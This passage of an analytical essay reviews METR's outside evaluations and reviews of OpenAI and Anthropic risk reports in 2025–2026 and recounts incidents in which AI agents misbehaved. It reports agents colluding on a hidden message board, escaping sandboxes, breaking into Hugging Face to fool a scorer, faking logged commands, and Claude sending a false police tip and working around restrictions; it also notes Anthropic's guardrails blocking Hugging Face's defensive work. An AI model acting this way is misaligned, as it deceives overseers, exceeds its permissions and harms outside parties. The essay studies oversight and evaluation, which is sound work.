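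The conclusion may well be right, but it is only partly independent of OpenAI. METR was in a similar position in November 2025, when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models. METR itself measured the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes, but its judgement also depended on OpenAI having made no risky changes to how it built or trained the model, which an outsider can hardly know without the company's help. Someone who already doubts OpenAI should give both confirmations less weight than METR's direct measurements.

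METR told readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight they could rely on, partly because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.

OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, since its monitoring would probably catch worse behaviour too. But METR would not necessarily be reassured if a later model misbehaved less often, because that model might have become better at avoiding detection. METR wrote that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell the difference, and the usual test before release does not provide that access.

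## October 2025 to May 2026: from testing models to reviewing developers' risk reports

An outside evaluator can also leave the testing to the developer and check whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. METR did this several times between October 2025 and May 2026. It first reviewed one OpenAI experiment, then a series of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argued that the risk from its models was acceptably low. It then assessed four companies at once.

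Reviewing a risk report takes much less computing power than testing a model. A review can also cover things that no test before release would show, such as how the company trained the model or what its monitoring has caught. But reviewers mostly see only the information the company chooses to give them.

### OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss

OpenAI had found that the ordinary version of gpt-oss was below its High threshold in every category it tracked. The company also made a costly attempt to fine-tune the model past that threshold, as a malicious user might, and asked METR and other outsiders to review the attempt.

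METR (2025) explained in October that OpenAI had set narrow rules for the review. Each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, either improve the elicitation or add a test, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days. The reviewers read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, which OpenAI had already put through the same process. METR did not consider whether releasing gpt-oss was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask about attackers with more resources than it had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily and then published the result.

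METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17, but METR's table lists eight as adopted, perhaps because METR considered one of the nine only partly addressed.

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that scores on ProtocolQA, a biology test, were reliable | Fixed faults that had inflated the scores and retested every model |
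| Fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Show how scores rise with more computing time | Published this for one test |
| State what computing power, skill and data the attacker has | Set this out in its paper |
| Separate refusals from real failures | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Give clear criteria for rating a model High | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |

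ProtocolQA measures whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. o3 had already beaten experts on OpenAI's other three biology tests, so this one could decide the rating if OpenAI required a model to beat experts on all four before rating it High. METR could not find out whether that was the rule. OpenAI first said it reached its ratings through a holistic process. Later it said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them.

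In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned models were less capable overall than o3, and that o3 was below its High threshold. METR's recommendations made the comparison with o3 more reliable. However, whether o3 was below High depended on thresholds METR had not seen, so METR could vouch for much of the experiment but not for OpenAI's conclusion.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication. It asked METR to remove a comparison between the published paper and the earlier draft, because it considers drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change. However, the comparison was in METR's discussion of the thresholds, the one urgent point that OpenAI had not addressed to METR's satisfaction.

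OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it hoped to use such reviews wherever it was impractical for outsiders to run a test themselves. That is sensible as long as the reviewers can see the standard the company applies.

### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave outsiders a complete argument to criticise. It concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The report covers nine ways this could happen, including a model sabotaging safety research, poisoning its successors' training data, escaping the company's control, or distorting decisions inside a government.

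They relied on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of work on its own, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

METR began its review on 20 August 2025 and finished about two months later. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, samples of test data, and answers to an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had completed for GPT-5.

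One item on the checklist was whether Anthropic had trained the model's written reasoning to look acceptable. Anthropic first replied that any such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

The correction was important because much of the argument assumed that people could catch a misaligned model by reading its reasoning. A model may learn to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning if the company penalises it for writing them down. Anthropic's first answer seems to have been an honest mistake, which its staff discovered because an outsider asked. This is good evidence that a reviewer can add to the work of a capable in-house team without running a new test.

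METR's main objection also concerned hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was too weak to conceal its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR pointed out that concealing a goal might not be a complex task. The model could act on the goal by something like instinct, without writing it down. METR also thought Anthropic was too confident that evaluation awareness had not distorted its alignment tests. METR still agreed that the risk was low, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

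Anthropic dealt with many of METR's criticisms before publication. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. This improved the report, but readers could not see most of the draft's problems.

METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers against what its employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers who knew the subject, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview is a very weak check on a company's honesty. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power went into successive models.

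METR could vouch for the redactions only because it had the full text. It judged them small, clearly marked and reasonable, and Anthropic published some further details at METR's suggestion.

Holden Karnofsky, one of the report's four main authors, had advised METR when it was still a project at ARC. METR's criticisms do not read as if this tie softened them.

### A stronger model and a weaker argument

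In February 2026, Anthropic sent METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, a considerably more capable model. The company again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR agreed, but its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found several parts of the argument weak.

Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals came largely from simulated situations in which the model had a chance to misbehave. METR expected that the model could recognise these situations as artificial. The same problem had prevented Apollo from properly assessing it. Anthropic had not studied in depth how recognising a situation as artificial affected the model's behaviour.

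METR also pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring time horizons, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had searched the two models' runs for cheating in different ways. If the assessment missed small problems, it might have missed larger ones. METR therefore said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

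METR also thought that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. In 2025, Anthropic's conclusion had depended on no other major developer using Claude on a large scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. METR noticed that the new report left out this condition. Someone who hadn't read the earlier report would probably have missed the omission.

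Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and sent a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues. It had mostly agreed that Anthropic's training methods were relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and after reviewing the revised report it fully agreed. METR kept its objections about the alignment tests and the limits of the model's abilities.

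This time, METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended the review of the original report. Readers could therefore see which problems Anthropic had fixed after an outsider raised them.

Anthropic also told METR that an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious task unnoticed was flawed, and that the published result probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments, and both reactions seem right.

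Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not. METR changed only one minor point, to reveal less about how the model's training differed from its predecessor's. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

### The section on automated research

METR's review in May 2026 was harsher. In a February risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or its weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields.

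Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to assess Opus 4.6's autonomy, because models had become too good at most of its autonomy tests for the results to be conclusive. The company asked the employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the harness and tools. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

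At first, however, three employees had said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with all five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes problems with the survey questions, which METR had seen. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. The survey's title and opening line referred to the decision about the capability threshold, and the key question appeared under a label about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this could nudge people towards reassuring answers, as could following up only with those who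 had given worrying ones. METR also doubted that people accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because of its own trials with software developers.

The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 employees at random and none had said yes, as many as about 17% of all staff could still hold that view, since a sample of 16 would miss them all one time in twenty (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). In the original answers, 5 of the 16 (31%) said yes.

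METR also objected that AI can be dangerous before it fully automates research, which a better survey would not have addressed. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. METR wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early indicator for fields such as biology. It thought Anthropic was probably right to treat it that way, but said it lacked the expertise to investigate.

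METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone.

Anthropic seems to have been right about Opus 4.6, but its survey could easily have given the same result for a more dangerous model. METR was persuaded by months of uneventful public use, and that evidence doesn't exist in the cases where it is needed most, which are before a release and when a company keeps a model for itself.

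In the original version of its review, METR also found that Anthropic had miscounted by recording a "no" for one of the five employees, who never directly answered the question in the follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to say that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements, and it updated its review on that basis. These corrections would not affect the main objections. METR reviewed the same section of Anthropic's next risk report in November 2026.

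Anyone who knew how to design a survey could have found most of these flaws, but outsiders first had to see the questions.

### Four companies at once

METR had been planning broader assessments since 2025. Its *Progress Report* (2025) proposed assessing each company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of each model at release. By the time a model is released, the company may have been using it internally for a while.

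Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their full written reasoning. Each also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how the company monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026.

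METR asked whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to stop. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

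The conclusion about means came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategy and at anticipating an opponent.

To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. METR was right to treat cheating to finish a task as a different problem from wanting to escape.

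On opportunity, METR found that the best models still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. The companies' existing systems had caught many harmful actions, though the systems varied in quality.

Part of this reassurance came from the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. But an honest company can misjudge how its training has affected a model's reasoning, as Anthropic had shown the year before.

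Testing a single model could not have supported this conclusion, because the danger depends on what a company lets its agents do and how closely it watches them. A single company's in-house team could not have reached it either, because it would not have had access to its rivals' internal models and incident reports.

Under the trial's terms, no company could veto METR's public report, whereas OpenAI had to approve the gpt-oss summary and Anthropic could have blocked the 2026 reviews. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

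But any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If companies with worrying results are more likely to withdraw, those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to one. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced such decisions.

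METR also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Leaving out claims it can't defend is good practice, but readers need to know whether it held flattering claims to the same standard. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though a customer or legislator might have wanted those more than a verdict on the industry.

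METR deserves credit for disclosing all this. It wrote in the report that the trial was not designed to provide robust accountability, and in its progress report to supporters it called the work the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind so far, both of which may well be true.

### How much assurance the reviews gave

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels are based on the whole audit, including its methods and how far the auditor has to trust the company. The same month, Charnock and colleagues proposed a set of access levels that covers only what an evaluator receives.

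| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could catch | When feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; queries to several versions of one system; some non-public information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the model's workings; internal records; interviews across the company | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results; practice that departs from policy | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
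| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections; checks on the hardware itself | Deliberate deception by a company with ample resources | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They cite METR's pilot sabotage review as an example of AAL-1. Three of their co-authors were METR staff, so hostility to METR can't explain the low rating.

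The gpt-oss review probably fell short of AAL-1, because METR examined one experiment under narrow rules and ran no tests of its own as part of the review. The two Anthropic reviews in 2026 belong at AAL-1. The discovery of the miscounted survey answer doesn't justify rating them AAL-2, because METR learned of it from Anthropic and saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, whereas an AAL-2 auditor would have spoken to the employees directly.

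The *Frontier Risk Report* came out four months after the levels, so Brundage and colleagues did not rate it, but AAL-1 with some features of AAL-2 seems a fair rating. The report had the broad scope of AAL-2, since METR looked at how whole companies used and monitored their models. METR also had some of the access of an AAL-2 auditor, including access to the models' reasoning, and one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for three weeks. But METR depended on the companies for most of what it knew about their internal practices, whereas an AAL-2 auditor would mainly use evidence it had gathered itself.

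At both levels, auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them. METR's reviews should therefore be most useful to someone who thinks the developers are honest but may be careless or overconfident, since METR repeatedly found such errors. They are much less useful to someone who suspects a developer of hiding things.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company. METR could not do this publicly in the *Frontier Risk Report*, because readers could not have distinguished a company that withdrew from one that had never taken part.

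## July to October 2026: the agent incidents and the disputes over OpenAI's safety staff

In May 2026, METR published its judgement that agents inside the leading AI companies could plausibly start a small operation of their own without human knowledge or permission. That month, agents that OpenAI was training began leaving each other messages in a place where nobody had meant them to communicate. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at another company.

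### The break-in at Hugging Face

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that much of the industry uses. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. It had switched off its models' safeguards against hacking to measure their full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents all installed software from one shared store, and they found ways to use it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

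About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested in June.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had seen several warnings before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Staff saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using such boards a month later |
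| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced this to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a crash, responders found that someone had taken control of the software store | Took the store offline, rebuilt it, and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face, which then shut them out | Did not notice |
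| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began to investigate and stopped the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face recognised two of them | Told Hugging Face of the likely link, and the public a day later |

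Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack first, and OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face first tried to fight the intruders with Anthropic's models. The models' safety guardrails blocked much of this work, so Hugging Face switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Accounts differ on how long the break-in lasted. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) put it at months, and the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) at six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's timeline both date the attack itself to 11–13 July. The six-day figure roughly matches how long the agents had been using their main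 message board by then, and "months" fits the unauthorised messaging, which began in May. OpenAI also found that agents had used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face on 26 May, but saw no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

### What METR found

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third visit they got nearly 1,200, covering most of the agents that had used the main message board.

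To check whether this second set was complete, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Readers therefore do not have to trust OpenAI's selection. The need for such trust was a weakness of many earlier reviews.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Some agents handed out work to hundreds of others. Some persuaded agents with little computing budget left to give up their own chance of success by running experiments that would help the rest. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, although their written reasoning showed they knew it was outside their assigned tasks.

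METR also reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. The agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes within hours of setting up the board, and many were already confident that their tasks were impossible to solve honestly. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the codes. The difference between the two accounts matters for preventing a repeat, because better protection for the answers would not have removed the main motive.

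The two reports are hardest to reconcile on whether the agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its data, in which an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's monitors may use different logs from the ones it gave METR, but if they don't, OpenAI's reassurance is too strong.

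Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, added in a short summary that the agents were mostly trying to trick the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

OpenAI contributed more on the causes. It found that 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar behaviour during training. In one training run, the research model increasingly often probed parts of its environment that it was not supposed to touch, and sometimes earned a reward for it.

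This part of the explanation rests on OpenAI's account alone, because METR's agreement with the company did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The agreement also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, the messaging in May, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents could read 956 stored secrets in those systems, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

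METR could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to state explicitly that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. METR had little choice in the six days it had, but its reliance on Sol is a reason to trust its counts more than its impressions of what the agents were like.

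OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It admitted that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

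### Would an outside test have caught it?

OpenAI's security tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and competent people investigated both times. The failure was mostly in interpreting the alerts. In June, the responders knew that agents under test had built a message board and were using the software store to reach other parts of the network, but they let the test continue. In July, they repaired the store, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how important the messages between agents were.

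OpenAI had also focused on monitoring the reasoning of agents that wrote code for its staff, and had paid less attention to agents in research tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI reached this conclusion after it knew what to look for, and METR had agreed not to assess the safeguards.

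In June, METR judged that OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch worse misbehaviour than it had caught so far. The attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later also weakens that judgement, because the monitoring missed it entirely.

An outside evaluator testing a finished model before release would probably not have done better. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model, so the evaluator would not have tested it. The cheating METR found in Sol was a useful warning about how that model behaves on hard tasks. But METR's test could not have revealed what would happen when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents together, let some run for days, and gave them a shared store they could use to communicate.

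The released product also behaves differently from the research setup. OpenAI found that its usual harness and standing instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If one run in 20 went wrong in the research setup and one in 2,000 with the product's protections, an evaluator who ran the product 600 times would have only about a 26% chance of seeing any failure (1 − 0.9995⁶⁰⁰).

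An outsider would have needed to see the records of internal tests in May or June, and might still have failed, because OpenAI's own responders had looked at much of the same evidence. But someone with no stake in finishing the evaluation might have pressed harder to stop it. This supports admitting embedded evaluators, as both OpenAI and Anthropic later promised to do, more than it supports additional testing just before release.

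Independent investigators can also help after an incident. The Decoder reported that METR had proposed that AI companies systematically log such cases, and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the investigation. The researchers would try to find out what motivated the misbehaviour and how training produced those motives. OpenAI let METR investigate the motives but not how training produced them.

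### Anthropic's disclosures

Agents from Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, got out of their tests. Axios reported that both companies said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

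In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police were unhappy mainly that Anthropic took two months to find and report the tip, a delay they called "unacceptable".

The tip did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but Anthropic took much longer to discover it. A single odd form submission is harder to spot than hundreds of agents crashing a server. Both companies eventually disclosed what they found, though Anthropic apparently could have kept quiet about a tip that the police had already discarded. In-house staff can evidently find such incidents, but outsiders cannot estimate from these cases how many the staff miss.

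### The dispute over Preparedness

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the break-in. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its risk areas, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget corrected its own story and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led Preparedness. TNW added OpenAI's denial to its article and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

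Neither side disputes that OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff. After about five months as head of Preparedness, Scandinaro stayed at the company to study AI systems that improve themselves. Whether the team still exists depends partly on how one defines a team, since its former head has moved on and its subjects have separate leaders. OpenAI had already spread some of the work across several teams by April 2025, so the change may have been smaller than the headlines suggested.

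A single team can compare risks across subjects and notice when two risks combine. It also gives the board and the public one person to hold responsible. That person may find it easier to say that a release should wait if they work apart from the people building the model.

The argument for dividing the work is that a biologist or security specialist who works closely with the engineers will learn about problems sooner and be better placed to fix them. TNW pointed out that a company can file its warnings with a central team and then forget them. OpenAI also classified its Astra model as Critical for cyber risk after the reorganisation, so the new structure could still produce an unwelcome result.

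The break-in is evidence for some central authority, because different groups at OpenAI had seen different signs of trouble and nobody had put them together in time. OpenAI seems to accept this for emergencies, since after the attack it planned to centralise incident response and clarify who could order a halt. It could sensibly do this and still leave the testing to specialists.

People outside OpenAI had trouble even finding out what had happened. Throughout August, journalists and the company disagreed about whether its best-known safety team existed.

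### The three dismissals

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals the same day, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Journal reported an allegation that the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

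The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported their side in more detail. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, which the company itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

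OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the violations a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information the researchers had shared or which rules they had broken.

Outsiders can't settle this from the published evidence. OpenAI has real secrets, and an employee whose job includes talking to METR isn't entitled to decide alone what METR may see. But a company that wanted to discourage frank conversations with an investigator could give the same explanation. Even if OpenAI can't publish the details without revealing its secrets, an independent person could examine them privately and report whether OpenAI's account was fair.

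The effect of the dismissals on other staff depends only partly on who was right. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. During its investigation, METR had interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and relied on them to understand the data. If employees now think they could lose their jobs over a misjudged conversation with METR, they may say less, even when OpenAI has approved the conversation.

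This fear could also stop staff from passing warnings on within the company. In the earlier worked example, a strong in-house team had a 20% chance of leaving a detected danger unreported, and a model it called safe had a 5.7% chance of being dangerous. If fear doubled the chance of non-reporting to 40%, the chance that a model called safe was dangerous would rise to 9.7%, even though the team's tests were no worse.

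Like any employer, OpenAI decides who works on its safety teams, how it organises them and what they may tell outsiders. The public therefore can't treat an in-house team's silence as strong evidence that nothing is wrong, however able its members are. The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. These monitors would depend on OpenAI for access, but they would not be employees it could fire.

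### The companies' own pauses

Both companies also chose to slow down. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack on 25 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This response was much more cautious than the one in June, when staff let an evaluation continue after tracing scans of the internal network to its agents. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order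 to halt.

Anthropic's larger pause came later, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted it. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

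These pauses are stronger evidence of restraint than the ten-day delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, because they held up work on the companies' most valuable products and the companies announced or explained them instead of leaving reporters to find out. They make it harder to argue that commercial pressure always overrides safety staff.

But a pause can be costly to a company and still do little to reduce the danger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay's value therefore depends mainly on what Anthropic's staff fix during it, and on whether outsiders can check that the fixes work.

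## September to December 2026: outside evaluators at work inside the companies

Outside evaluators usually received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo wrote on 29 September that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

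Apollo's first reason for placing outside evaluators inside companies is that some of the worst risks may arise while only the developer is using a model. A misaligned model could start a rogue deployment inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor, long before any outsider saw it. Many risks also depend as much on the company's practices as on the model. An evaluator with access only to the model can't find out whether the company monitors every place the model runs, or how staff respond to alerts. Apollo's last reason is evaluation awareness, which had already prevented it from properly assessing Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator inside the company could compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary work.

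The Hugging Face attack supports the first two points well, since most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. It is weaker evidence that employee-like access would be enough, because OpenAI's own responders had that access and still let the test continue. Apollo also stood to gain, as it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Its argument is still sound, though embedded work supplements testing before release rather than replacing it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that METR published on 22 September.

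### The promises

Earlier in September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised roughly what Apollo wanted. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.

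Amodei called such access the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. If several companies agreed to slow down, each would want to know whether the others were complying. The agreement Barnes had hoped for in 2023 faced the same problem. Amodei now had a specific remedy, which he compared to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees.

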